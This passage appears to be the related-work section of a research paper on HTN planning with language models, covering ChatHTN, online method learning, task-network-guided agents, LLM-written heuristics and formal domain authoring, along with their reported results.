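*SHOP2* (2011) describes a classical HTN planner that decomposes tasks using handwritten methods, which represent the "standard operating procedures" of a field. If a plan turns out to be infeasible, the planner backtracks and tries another method. It can do this reliably because each action has exact preconditions and effects. HTN-Orchestrate can take on questions for which nobody has written methods, but a web search has no exact effects to check, so the system relies on a model's judgment of the evidence.

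*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) introduced the approach behind Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner, in which a language model fills gaps in the written methods. ChatHTN uses ChatGPT for this and checks for the intended effects after every decomposed task, including tasks that the written methods handle. Any plan it returns is therefore correct, even though ChatGPT's suggestions may be wrong.

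They tested one problem in each of three domains: package transport, household work, and search and rescue. They removed either one method or all the methods for one task, and the planner always found a correct plan within five attempts, though it needed four or five for some missing methods at the top of the transport hierarchy. When they made the problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still suggested steps, but the planner returned no plan.

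*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends ChatHTN to turn each successful ChatGPT answer into a reusable method, since repeating a query takes time and risks a wrong answer. If ChatGPT gives the steps for a drone to rescue Maria, the system works backward from the result to find which facts those steps depended on. It then replaces "Maria" with a variable so that the method also works for John. With learning, the system called ChatGPT less often and solved at least as many problems. However, the learned methods were fixed sequences of primitive actions. A method learned from a location with two survivors could rescue exactly two, so the system needed a new method for three.

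The 2026 version can learn methods that contain compound tasks. Xu and Muñoz-Avila found in that work that learning while solving large problems was unreliable. A suggested decomposition could look fine but lead to a dead end much later, and the planner then had to backtrack one step at a time, querying the model again as it went. In two of the four domains, it ran out of its 30 allowed queries on medium and large problems. Learning first on tiny problems, starting with the simplest tasks, solved this. HTN-Orchestrate avoids the long backtracking by returning straight to the root, but it saves no decompositions, so it plans every question from scratch.

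A task network can also guide a language-model agent without a formal planner checking its actions. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) gave an agent one subtask at a time from a network and had a second model check each subtask before the agent moved on. In a block-stacking task, a 120-billion-parameter model succeeded on less than 5% of the hardest problems without a network and about 70% with a handwritten one. A 20-billion-parameter model with a network did better than the larger model without one. Networks written by a language model also helped, but less consistently.

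Some of this gain came from fixing a basic fault in the larger model, which often reread the same two files until it ran out of steps when it had no network. A model that reliably keeps its own notes would probably benefit less.

Language models can also help a classical planner search faster. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) kept the human-written methods and had models write heuristics, functions that estimate how much work remains, which the planner uses to try the most promising options first. With the model and search algorithm for each domain fixed in advance, the planner solved 143 of 180 benchmark problems using these heuristics, compared with 132 and 130 using two standard ones. The best configuration of PANDA, a leading conventional planner, solved 153. A bad heuristic can slow the search, but it can't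 make the planner accept an invalid plan.

Writing a complete set of formal tasks and methods is harder. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write hierarchical and non-hierarchical models from plain-language descriptions. Only about 1% of the hierarchical models had valid syntax, compared with 20% of the non-hierarchical ones. Results can be much better with newer models and a better procedure. In *Multi-Pass LLM Compilation for HTN Domain Authoring*, Jacopin and Takahashi divided the work into three stages with a check after each. Both models they tested passed all the quality checks with this procedure, compared with about 48% without it. The test covered only one robotics example, with three runs per setup.
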